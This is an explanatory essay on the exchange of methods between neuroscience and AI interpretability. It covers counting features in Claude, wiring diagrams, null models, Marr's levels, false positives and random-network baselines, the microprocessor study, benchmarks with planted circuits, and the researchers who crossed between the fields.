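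A curve lets an attention head compare the count with the line's width. As a simplification, put count *i* on a circle at an angle of 2*i* degrees and width *k* at 2*k* degrees. The head measures how well they match with a dot product, which is

cos(2(*k* − *i*)°)

This is greatest when the line is full. If the head first turns the count forward by 10 degrees, the match becomes

cos(2(*k* − *i* − 5)°)

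which is greatest when five characters remain, whatever the width. On a straight line, the match would be the product *i* × *k*, which has no peak at any particular distance from the end.

This simple circle would be imprecise, since the match is still about 0.99 when eight characters remain. The real curve separates neighbouring counts better by bending through more dimensions. Claude also uses several "boundary heads" that turn the curve by different amounts. One head alone would fail to distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but together the heads cover the whole range. Gurnee and colleagues liken the features these heads activate to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is at a certain distance from a wall.

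The model's late layers represent the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary scored 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers also used their account to cause the model to make mistakes. They found that some counting heads attend to the symbols "@@", which mark positions in records of changes to computer code. Inserting these symbols into ordinary prose diverted the heads' attention and disrupted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that did serious damage mostly came from code. This is good evidence for their account, because they used it to predict a mistake that nobody would otherwise have looked for.

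Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and patching but made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They made progress with the features only after measuring how each one responded to text of known width, much as a physiologist measures a tuning curve. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* later found similar hill-shaped responses in other models, and reported that automatic descriptions of the features often miss their role in counting.

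A list of ten features and their interactions can be accurate and still hide the simpler curve. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". They could avoid it here because they knew which quantity to plot, but they say researchers still need methods that find such shapes automatically.

### Wiring diagrams and circuits

In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The diagram, together with experiments that killed chosen neurons, helped researchers work out particular reflexes, such as how the worm backs away from a touch. But as He and colleagues note, the map alone did not explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. It shows which neurons connect but generally not whether a connection excites or inhibits, and chemicals that spread between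 neurons can change what a circuit does.

Larger projects to map the human brain raised similar hopes. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, quote the verdict that these projects "overpromised and underdelivered". One reason they give is that parts of the brain rarely correspond one to one with steps of an algorithm. The other is that researchers who claim to start without a theory still have to choose what to measure.

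*Zoom In* began a comparable project for artificial networks in 2020, with the advantage of known weights. Olah and colleagues proposed that features are the basic units of a network, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur in different networks. In one such circuit, InceptionV1's car detector combines window detectors in the upper part of its receptive field with wheel detectors in the lower part.

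Weights are harder to read in a transformer, where many neurons are polysemantic and attention changes which words influence each other. In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which map the computation for a single prompt. Each node is a feature active on that prompt, and each arrow shows how much one feature adds to or subtracts from another. In the simplest case, a feature with an activation of 2 contributes 1 through a connection of weight 0.5. In the graph for the "aluminum" prompt, features for the previous line's width and the current position activate features for the distance to the edge. These combine with features for the planned word to predict a line break.

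Neuroscientists distinguish structural connectivity (which neurons are wired together) from effective connectivity (how neurons influence each other during a task). An attribution graph is closer to effective connectivity, so it avoids one weakness of the worm's wiring diagram. But a graph for one prompt may not describe what the model does on another.

### Rewired networks as a baseline

Any large graph contains patterns that look meaningful. Network neuroscientists, who study brains as graphs, check such patterns against null models, which are comparison networks that lack the structure in question. A common one keeps each node's number of connections and scrambles the rest. The researcher picks two connections, A–B and C–D, and replaces them with A–D and C–B, provided that neither already exists. Each of the four nodes still has as many connections as before. After thousands of swaps,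 the researcher counts the pattern again, repeats the process to get many scrambled networks, and calculates

*z* = (observed count − average count in the scrambled networks) / standard deviation

Suppose a network contains 60 triangles, groups of three nodes that all connect to each other. If scrambled versions average 20 with a standard deviation of 5, *z* is 8, and the number of connections alone can't explain the triangles. If the scrambled versions average 58 instead, *z* is 0.4, and the triangles are probably a by-product of a few highly connected nodes. In 2002 Ron Milo and colleagues used this kind of comparison to find unusually common wiring patterns in several networks, including the worm's.

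This null model needs some adaptation for a transformer. Where every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, no swap is possible because all the possible connections already exist. The null model makes more sense for attribution graphs, which researchers usually prune to the strongest connections, but the swaps would have to preserve the direction of the connections and the order of the layers.

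*A Path Already Walked*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a careful transfer of such tools. It sets out what a graph of a transformer must specify for the comparison to be meaningful, and lists eight predictions with criteria for rejecting each one. It reports no experiments on transformers. Scrambling a graph takes much less computation than training a dictionary, so testing whether these null models would change anyone's conclusions should be fairly easy.

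### Marr's levels

People can have a system's complete wiring diagram and still be puzzled by it if they don't know what the system is for. In the 1970s the vision scientist David Marr, at first with Tomaso Poggio, distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system does and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents information and which steps it follows, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. In an example he and colleagues use, a cash register adds prices, may do so in decimal digits with carrying, and may be built from gears or silicon.

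For Claude's line breaks, the computational level is the rule that a new line starts if the current character count plus the length of the next word exceeds the line width. The algorithm keeps the count, estimates the remaining space and compares it with the length of the next word. The implementation is the set of attention heads and directions that carry out these steps.

Three papers in 2024 urged interpretability researchers to use these levels. He et al. argued that most studies address implementation and neglect the computational level. Before looking for a deception circuit, for example, researchers should define deception in a language model and establish when it occurs. Vilas et al. objected that many studies find a component that affects behaviour and call it a mechanism without explaining what the component does. They pointed out that neuroscientists had long known which brain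 areas process speech, but understood the areas' functions better only after proposing specific computational steps. Davies and Khakzar, in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, divided the middle level into the study of representations and the study of algorithms.

Not all neuroscientists would start by defining the function. György Buzsáki has argued that terms like "memory" come from folk psychology, and that researchers should first document what neurons do and then ask what functions they could serve. The line-length study gives some support to both approaches. The researchers chose a task they could define exactly, but their early guesses about the model's variables were wrong, and they corrected those guesses by examining features they had not specified in advance.

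There is little evidence that the proposals changed common practice. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace occasional use of "mechanism" in Marr's sense among language researchers to 2018, and in 2024 He and colleagues described Marr's ideas as far from commonplace in machine learning. Wes Gurnee worked on both that 2024 paper and the later line-length study, but the line-length study presents its lessons in terms of features and geometry rather than Marr's levels.

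### Which omissions were mistakes?

Fixed-point analysis has no lag by the rule used here, because the paper that introduced it already used it to explain artificial networks. Researchers first applied it to a real language task six years later. Interpretability researchers lost little by not using it on transformers, though it could become useful again for models that apply the same layers repeatedly.

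Circular features look like a reinvention. Mark Churchland and colleagues described rotating activity in the motor cortex during reaching in 2012, ten years before Ziming Liu and colleagues reported circles in small networks trained on arithmetic. The gap may be longer if earlier work on brains is counted. Engels and colleagues build on the work on those small networks and on sparse autoencoders. Researchers borrowed the comparison with place cells 54 years after those cells were discovered, but it helped them interpret the features more than find them. It was reasonable to start with single directions, since dictionaries of them led researchers to both the circles and the counting curve, though it would have been a mistake to stop there.

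The circuits programme followed the worm's connectome by 34 years. Olah knew about connectomes and had reason to expect more from a wiring diagram with known weights, so he was not simply ignoring neuroscience. Network null models are a more likely case of neglect. Milo's paper came 24 years before the ICML proposal, but until someone tries the method on a transformer, nobody can say how much the field has lost by not using it. Marr and Poggio set out their levels in 1976, 42 years before the use that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite and 48 years before the three proposals. Researchers could have followed the framework's most practical advice, to define a behaviour before searching for its mechanism, without adopting Marr's terms.

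## False positives and tests on systems whose workings are known

Comparing a network with scrambled copies of itself is one guard against false positives. More generally, researchers can test a method on a system that lacks the structure they are looking for, to see whether the method finds it anyway. They can also test it on a system whose workings they already know, to see whether it gets the right answer. Neuroimaging researchers adopted such checks after a series of embarrassments.

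### What went wrong in neuroimaging

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They tested each voxel separately for a response, at a threshold that allowed one false positive per thousand tests. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, some of them in a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity. Chance alone should produce about eight. When they applied standard corrections for the number of tests, none passed.

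The same thing can easily happen with a language model. Suppose someone takes 50 principal components from each of 12 layers and tests whether each one correlates with the sentiment of a text, at the usual threshold of 0.05. That makes 600 tests, so about 30 components will pass even if none is related to sentiment. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. At 0.05/600, or about 0.00008, the chance of any false positives is at most 5%, though weak real effects will often go undetected.

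Correcting for the number of tests doesn't prevent circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to choose voxels and to measure the strength of the effect in them. Suppose they scan 20 people, correlate each voxel's activity with a personality score, and keep the voxels with p < 0.001. A correlation has to reach about 0.68 to pass, so the surviving voxels will show an average correlation of at least 0.68 even if they contain only noise. A stricter threshold raises this minimum and so exaggerates the effect more.

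Edward Vul and colleagues suspected this in 2009 because many correlations in social neuroscience looked too high to be possible. The expected correlation between two measurements can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.8 for a questionnaire and 0.7 for a scan, the limit is about 0.75, but some studies reported more than 0.8. Vul's group asked the researchers how they had arrived at their figures, and just over half had used the same data to select voxels and measure them. The same year, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues found circular analyses in 42% of 134 fMRI papers from leading journals. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing voxels with one part of the data and measuring the effect with another.

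Interpretability researchers run the same risk whenever they pick the best of many components. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 attention heads. If researchers train a probe on each head and test all the probes on the same 100 examples, where guessing gives 50%, the best probe will score about 66% by luck even if no head carries the relevant information. They would have to test it on fresh examples to find out that it is no better than the others.

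In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested the standard fMRI software. They took scans of healthy people at rest and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task, in about three million group comparisons. A correct method should have found an effect in 5% of them. Some common methods for detecting clusters of active voxels found an effect in up to 70%, largely because they made wrong assumptions about how noise is correlated between neighbouring voxels. Another method shuffles the group labels many times and compares the real result with the shuffled ones. It requires fewer assumptions, and its false positive rate mostly stayed close to 5%.

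Careful analysts can disagree about the same data. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the data the same way, and an average of 20% of teams disagreed with the majority on each hypothesis.

Russell Poldrack had questioned a different step in 2006. Researchers often saw activity in a region and concluded that people must be using the mental process associated with it. He called this reverse inference and checked it with a database of earlier experiments. Broca's area was active in 19% of the comparisons that involved language and in 8.5% of the others. If language was as likely as not to begin with, seeing activity there raises its probability to

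0.19 / (0.19 + 0.085) = 0.69

which is not much better than a guess. An auditor makes the same inference on seeing that a feature labelled "deception" is active in a language model and concluding that the model is lying. The feature may be just as active when the model reads a spy novel.

### Explanations of untrained networks

A network with random weights is the nearest thing in AI to Bennett's salmon, since it has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. The classifier could no longer recognize anything, so explanations of its decisions should have changed. Some methods passed this test, but others, such as guided backpropagation, produced much the same maps after the later layers had been randomized. These maps mostly trace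 edges in the picture, and people easily mistake the outline of a bird for evidence that the network based its decision on the bird. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a method that returned pure noise would also pass.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had randomized in several ways. Another language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. They scored each description by testing whether a model given the description could tell correctly marked passages from wrongly marked ones. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance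 only in a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random vector.

The control suggests why random networks do so well. In an ordinary random network, a given word always enters as the same vector, and the random layers change that vector but leave it distinguishable from those of other words. An autoencoder can then find a feature that fires on one rare word, which is easy to describe correctly.

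To look for a difference that the scores miss, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different word fragments, using entropy:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Here *p* is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on each fragment. A feature that fires on only one fragment has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if later features are more abstract. In random models, it was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way. So training changes the features, but the usual scores hardly reflect the change.

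Methods that test causes can support many different explanations of the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in 536 consistent ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps when the researchers swapped activations between runs. This gave another 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

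The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but only up to about four gates.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, as mentioned earlier, that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. If every input puts the network into a different internal state, that state identifies the input, and a flexible mapping can look up the algorithm's intermediate result as if in a table. After a swap, the mapping only has to put the network into an internal state that produces the answer the algorithm requires, and the proof assumes little more than that such states exist.

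They confirmed this on the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. With nonlinear mappings, language models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm in 100% of swaps, even though the models couldn't do the task. This is Hewitt and Liang's problem with powerful probes again, except that here the mapping is part of the intervention as well as the measurement. Restricting the mappings to linear ones avoids the problem, but then the result depends on the assumption that the network stores information linearly, which researchers have good reason to doubt in some cases.

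### *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collected these results and added one of their own. They gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several principal components correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

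The comparison with the salmon fits only part of the evidence. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so its active voxels were noise and disappeared after the right correction. A BERT with random weights does receive the sentences, so "wonderful" and "terrible" produce different activations whatever the weights are, and a probe can learn from labelled examples which activations go with which label. The probe's success is therefore real and would hold up on any amount of new data. But it doesn't show that BERT worked out the sentiment, and the same problem arises in decoding from the retina. Some of the correlated components may be false positives like the salmon's voxels, and others may reflect the words.

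Méloux and colleagues accept that the salmon's problem was easier to fix. They distinguish four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- The researchers had too little data to estimate it accurately.
- No explanation of the kind they allowed fits the network well, for example because they considered only linear features.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- They measured one thing and claimed another, as when someone measures how much a component affects the output and concludes that the network stores a fact there.

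As a first remedy, they propose a test against random networks. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* randomized copies, and computes

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 100 copies does as well as the trained network, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05.

They tried this on three probing tasks. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the copies grew in later layers and 1,000 sentences may be too few to show that the difference is significant. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies.

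The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. The researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers after them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers therefore add some geographic information, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. Randomizing the word vectors too would have tested whether training as a whole contributed anything, rather than what the layers contributed.

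Random copies can't solve the problem that several explanations can fit at once. Take the system from the discussion of lesions, whose output is the larger of A and B, and suppose A and B both copy an input *X* that is 0 or 1. To test a candidate circuit, a researcher removes everything outside it and checks whether the circuit still gives the right output.

| | Output when *X* = 0 | Output when *X* = 1 | *X* = 0, A set to 1 | *X* = 0, B set to 1 |
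|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits behave correctly on every ordinary input, so neither more data nor a stricter threshold can separate them. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. In the last two columns, where someone sets one part directly, only the circuit with both parts responds as the full system does. But this test works because we already know where the two pathways are. In a large network, some pathways may take over only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them. Self-repair in language models suggests that such pathways are common.

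This paper openly borrowed its warning from the salmon scan, 16 years later. But interpretability researchers had used random baselines long before, in Adebayo's study and in work on probes from 2018. Anthropic's first large study of sparse autoencoders, in 2023, also included a randomized one-layer model. Statisticians have compared results with shuffled data since the 1930s, so the idea did not depend on the salmon scan. But researchers had not made a habit of running the comparison every time.

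### How damaging are the random-network results?

One reply is that a random network still computes something, and a good method should describe it. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Language contains many concepts that each appear rarely, and in their toy examples random layers preserved or even increased this sparse structure. The single-word features that an autoencoder finds in a random network may therefore accurately describe what the network computes. On this view, the error is treating a high score as evidence of learned computation.

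The results also don't hold for every model. In Anthropic's one-layer model, description scores did distinguish trained weights from random ones, and the gap was wider in the smaller Pythia models than in the larger ones. Another group found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, don't correspond to a single input the way a rare word does, so a random network can't simply pass them along from its input.

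Some philosophers object to the demand for a unique explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that biologists explain the same organism through molecules, cells and organs without asking which account is the true one, and argue that researchers should similarly judge a way of dividing up a network by whether it helps them predict and control the network.

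This is a sensible answer to someone who insists on a single right level of description, but it doesn't explain the XOR result. Méloux and colleagues held the level and the purpose constant and still found explanations that contradicted each other about which neurons do what. Whether that matters depends on how the explanation will be used. Any of the 85 circuits will do for predicting outputs on ordinary inputs. But a circuit that leaves out a second route to a forbidden behaviour would mislead someone trying to make sure that the model has no such route.

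### A microprocessor as a test animal

Neuroscientists had also worried that their tools would produce results from any system. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined colleagues trying to understand radios by shooting metal particles at them and cataloguing the faults. In 2014 Joshua Brown wrote a similar story, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. In it, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with display problems all have damage to the video card. She correctly concludes that the display depends on the video card, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

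Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out the experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had dissolved its casing in acid, photographed the silicon and traced every connection, so its 3,510 transistors could be simulated exactly. The researchers treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". Engineers understand this chip completely, so the researchers knew what a good explanation would look like. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves or adds numbers held in small stores called registers.

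They began with lesions, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. Damage to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 200 others each stopped two and 186 stopped only one. Damage to the rest had no effect. The transistors that stopped only one game do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, which happened to matter for that game and not for the others. A neuroscientist who saw only the lesion results might conclude that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors.

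For tuning curves, they counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel displayed. A few transistors had strong tuning, some with a single neat peak. None of the five they showed directly helps set brightness. The tuning probably arose because stages of the game differ both in brightness and in what the chip is doing.

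They then reduced the activity of all the transistors during *Space Invaders* to six components and compared these with 25 signals known to matter inside the chip. Some components closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. In an animal, these matches would count as a discovery about what the brain represents. The chip does use these signals, but knowing this reveals little about how it processes information. Neuroscientists will also recognize the procedure's flexibility. The researchers chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they displayed the clearest of the 150 possible correlations.

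Other methods also gave results familiar from neuroscience. Average activity in parts of the chip had rhythms like those of brain regions, although the rhythms were by-products. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated while large groups were strongly coordinated, as in the retina. An algorithm for finding cell types sorted the transistors into several kinds, although physically there is only one. A statistical test for which regions influence which others found some true connections, such as the registers' influence on the accumulator, where the chip keeps results. But for *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

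### Is a chip a fair test?

Results from a chip may not apply to brains. Neurons are noisy, come in many types, have thousands of inputs and were shaped by evolution, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. Jonas and Kording agree that generalizing requires care, but most of these differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It is small and does exactly the same thing every time, and the experimenter can change any part of it.

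The chip is also less specialized than a brain, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge. A general-purpose processor runs every program on the same parts, so looking for the part that handles *Donkey Kong* was bound to fail. Tuning can be informative in a brain even though it was misleading in the chip. In the MT experiments, when a current had an effect, the site's preferred direction nearly always predicted which way it would bias the monkey's choices. The lesion test was crude too, since it recorded only whether a game started. Jonas and Kording say lesions would have meant more if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, but they add that neuroscientists can rarely isolate one operation in an animal either.

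The chip study therefore shows that these methods can produce brain-like results that explain little, but it is weaker evidence of how often they do so when applied to brains.

Lindsay argued in 2022 that artificial networks would make a better test. Their units add up weighted inputs in parallel, as neuroscientists take neurons to do, and the networks learn their task instead of following a designer's plan. To test a tool, a network only has to satisfy the tool's assumptions. It can work differently from a brain, just as one tool can be valid for two species that solve a problem differently. Most networks have no rhythms and no random variation from trial to trial, so methods that analyse these can't be tested on them unless these features are added artificially.

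She proposed grading each tool by its results. The lowest grade is for results that nobody can interpret, the next for results that offer some intuition, the third for results specific enough to suggest an experiment, and the highest for results that the experiment confirms. For example, a method might separate a network's activity into patterns for the identity of a handwritten digit and patterns for the noise in the image. Removing the noise patterns should then make the network better at reading noisy digits. Researchers would choose the tools and networks in advance and publish the failures too.

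She argues, surprisingly, that nobody should know the answer beforehand. A researcher who knows that a chip contains adders may steer an ambiguous analysis towards adders, and tests on a system built to be understood will favour methods that find tidy mechanisms. In 2023 Lindsay and David Bau, who studies the internals of language models, developed the proposal in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*. They asked what such tests would reveal about networks, brains and, above all, the tools used to study them.

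### Networks with planted answers

Interpretability researchers have mostly taken the opposite approach and built networks whose workings they know. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, which translates a short program, such as one that sorts a list, directly into the weights of a transformer. A researcher can then check whether a method recovers the program. But the resulting weights are very different from trained ones, because they are mostly zeros and each variable has its own separate direction.

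InterpBench, published in 2024 by Rohan Gupta and colleagues, makes the networks more realistic by training them. The training rewards a network for responding to swapped activations as a chosen algorithm would, and penalizes any influence from parts outside the intended circuit. The group used these networks to compare methods that find circuits automatically. ACDC, a slow method that tests connections one at a time by patching, was among the best, as was a much faster method that estimates the same effects from gradients.

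Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025. It includes a network from InterpBench, but most of its tests use ordinary language models, whose true circuits nobody knows. For these models, it scores a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. Methods based on gradients or on learning which connections to keep did best. In a second set of tests, methods had to locate a particular intermediate variable, such as the digit carried in an addition. Distributed alignment search did best, and the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. Sutter's proof is a reason for some caution about distributed alignment search, though less so for the standard version, which uses linear mappings.

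In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested autoencoders on synthetic activations whose true features were known. They generated the activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the right number of features and the right sparsity. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs accounted for about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions, with one finding only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%, which shows that the task was possible.

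When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. This fits the theory that dictionaries find frequent features first. The data satisfied the assumptions on which autoencoders depend, so the failure is hard to attribute to unsuitable data. All four designs accounted for 71% of the variance and would have looked equally good if the true features had not been known.

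The same group then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These restricted versions scored about as well as normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well their features could be described and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model. One of the restrictions was mild, though, because it let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to any given feature, but moving within that limit can raise it to about 0.6. Good scores from that version therefore don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

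Planted circuits and Lindsay's test by experiment have complementary weaknesses. Planted circuits are the only way to count what a method has missed, but a method may recover the kind of structure its testers thought to plant and still miss what real training produces. A successful experiment may confirm an explanation that is only one of thousands, as in the XOR network.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

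Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham asked in 2025 whether any method could find circuits reliably. They analysed many versions of the problem for simple layered networks, such as finding the smallest set of neurons sufficient for a given behaviour. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, many of these problems have no algorithm that is both fast and always correct. For many of them, accepting an approximate answer or limiting features such as circuit size doesn't help.

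Some more modest goals are feasible. For example, an algorithm can quickly find a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron the circuit needs. It can remove neurons one at a time until the behaviour fails, then put the last one back. In the system with two redundant parts, removing A does no harm, but then removing B makes the behaviour fail, so the algorithm returns B as the circuit. If it starts with B, it returns A. Either result meets the modest goal, but which one it finds depends on the order of removal, and neither reveals the redundancy.

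These results describe the worst case. Engineers routinely solve large examples of problems that are intractable in theory, because the examples they meet have helpful structure. Trained networks may have such structure too, though nobody has shown that they do.

*Trading places*, the essay in The Transmitter, says such limits apply in both fields because both rely on the same tools. It cites the misleading interventions described earlier and also notes that a simplified picture of a network's activity can fit the original data but fail on new data. The essay argues that machine-learning researchers know these results but neuroscientists have hardly discussed them. It says researchers still use the old tools mainly because they lack better ones.

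Interpretability and neuroscience share these limits, but failures are easier to detect in artificial networks. An interpretability researcher can make a hundred copies of a model with random weights in an afternoon, plant a circuit in another model, and count how often a method is wrong. Neuroscientists can't make an untrained copy of a mouse's brain, so they have good reason to test new analysis methods on artificial networks first.

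## How people, venues and incentives shaped the exchange

When Morcos and his colleagues applied neuroscience's selectivity index to image networks in 2018, they included the warning that selective neurons may matter less than they seem to. Linear probes had appeared two years earlier without the equivalent warning about decoders, which language researchers worked out for themselves in 2019. Neuroscientists had published both warnings years before, so availability alone can't explain why only one was borrowed. The two methods were also introduced by different people, who published in different places and earned jobs and grants for different kinds of work. Some researchers may also have been right to think they could manage without the older literature.

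### Researchers who changed fields

Morcos is the best-documented case. According to AI Engineer's conference profile *Ari Morcos*, he studied physiology and neuroscience in San Diego, completed a doctorate in neurobiology at Harvard in 2016 on how neurons integrate information during decisions, and joined DeepMind the same year. In their 2018 review, Barrett and colleagues cite his Harvard research among the evidence that neurons with ambiguous tuning carry substantial information about a task. He had therefore helped to establish the warning he brought to AI against overlooking such neurons.

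David Barrett's speciality carried over less fully to interpretability research. The 2018 ablation study cited his theory of instant compensation, but its experiments couldn't show whether other units had taken over from the ablated ones.

Their review also described a 2014 experiment that steering researchers could have used. Patrick Sadtler and colleagues connected animals' neurons to a brain-machine interface, in which a decoder turned neural activity into an output, and then changed the decoder. The animals learned to use the new decoder if it required patterns of activity within their usual range, but not if it required patterns outside it. This suggests that the usual range reflects how the neurons work together. Five years before Turner's paper on steering, the review thus offered a reason to check whether a model's activations stay natural when pushed in a chosen direction.

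Matthew Leavitt, who joined Morcos at Facebook, also came from neuroscience. He and Morcos repeated an example from Ferenc Huszár, about a neuron that detects white noise, to show how a picture of a neuron's preferred input can mislead. If the neuron responds more strongly to images that are more probable as noise, the image that activates it most is plain grey, because every pixel then has its most probable value. Someone who saw only that image would call the neuron a grey detector, but real noise never looks plain grey. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values, and if each varies randomly with variance 1, a typical noise image lies about √12,288, or 111, units from the grey one.

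Both men have since left interpretability and founded DatologyAI, a company that selects and improves training data. Few people link the two fields, and each departure removes someone who might have raised an old objection at a planning meeting.

David Sussillo has worked in both fields for longer. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) introduces him as a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while holding an appointment at Stanford. He carried his fixed-point method between the fields himself, first helping to invent it and then applying it to language. Grace Lindsay and Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, like Sussillo, did their doctoral research in theoretical neuroscience at Columbia University, which suggests that there are few routes between the fields. Patrick Mineault, who led the 2024 review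 *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, has a doctorate in visual neuroscience from McGill University and works on both brains and AI at the Amaranth Foundation.

Lindsay has mostly argued that neuroscience should borrow from interpretability. In 2023 she wrote that interpretability researchers and neuroscientists have similar aims, so neuroscientists could look to interpretability for new methods. Her earlier proposal to try neuroscience's tools on artificial networks could also help interpretability researchers, because it would show which tools fail.

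Trained neuroscientists who brought methods into AI research seem to have brought more of the cautions with them. Sven Dähne, who co-wrote the neuroimaging paper on misleading decoder weights, applied its warning to image classifiers within four years. When Olshausen worked on the 2021 transformer paper, the team kept the slower optimization that makes features compete. Steering and linear probing have no clear link to a neuroscientist, and researchers in both areas later rediscovered the relevant problems.

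Training was not always enough to carry ideas over from neuroscience, though. Trenton Bricken had published with Olshausen and still chose a simple encoder for his sparse autoencoder, for defensible reasons. Been Kim co-wrote the 2017 paper with Dähne and then helped to introduce concept vectors taken from classifier weights, the practice the paper warned about. Nor was training always necessary, since *Curve Detectors* measured tuning curves more thoroughly after Brian Wandell, a vision scientist outside the team, pressed the researchers about it.

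These cases suggest that researchers mainly bring warnings about problems they have worked on themselves. A team that hires a neuroscientist gains one person's experience, which may not cover the next problem the team meets. But the sample is small and far from random, since people with doubts about single neurons may be more likely to choose projects where those doubts matter.

### Two communities studying language models

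Most researchers who examined language models in 2023 had never worked on brains. They belonged to two communities, and Saphra and Wiegreffe trace how this division came about.

The older community grew out of computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. By 2016 its members were looking for grammar inside recurrent networks. Many had trouble finding an audience until 2018, when the first BlackboxNLP workshop became one of the most popular at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference, where reviewers from the same field judged the papers.

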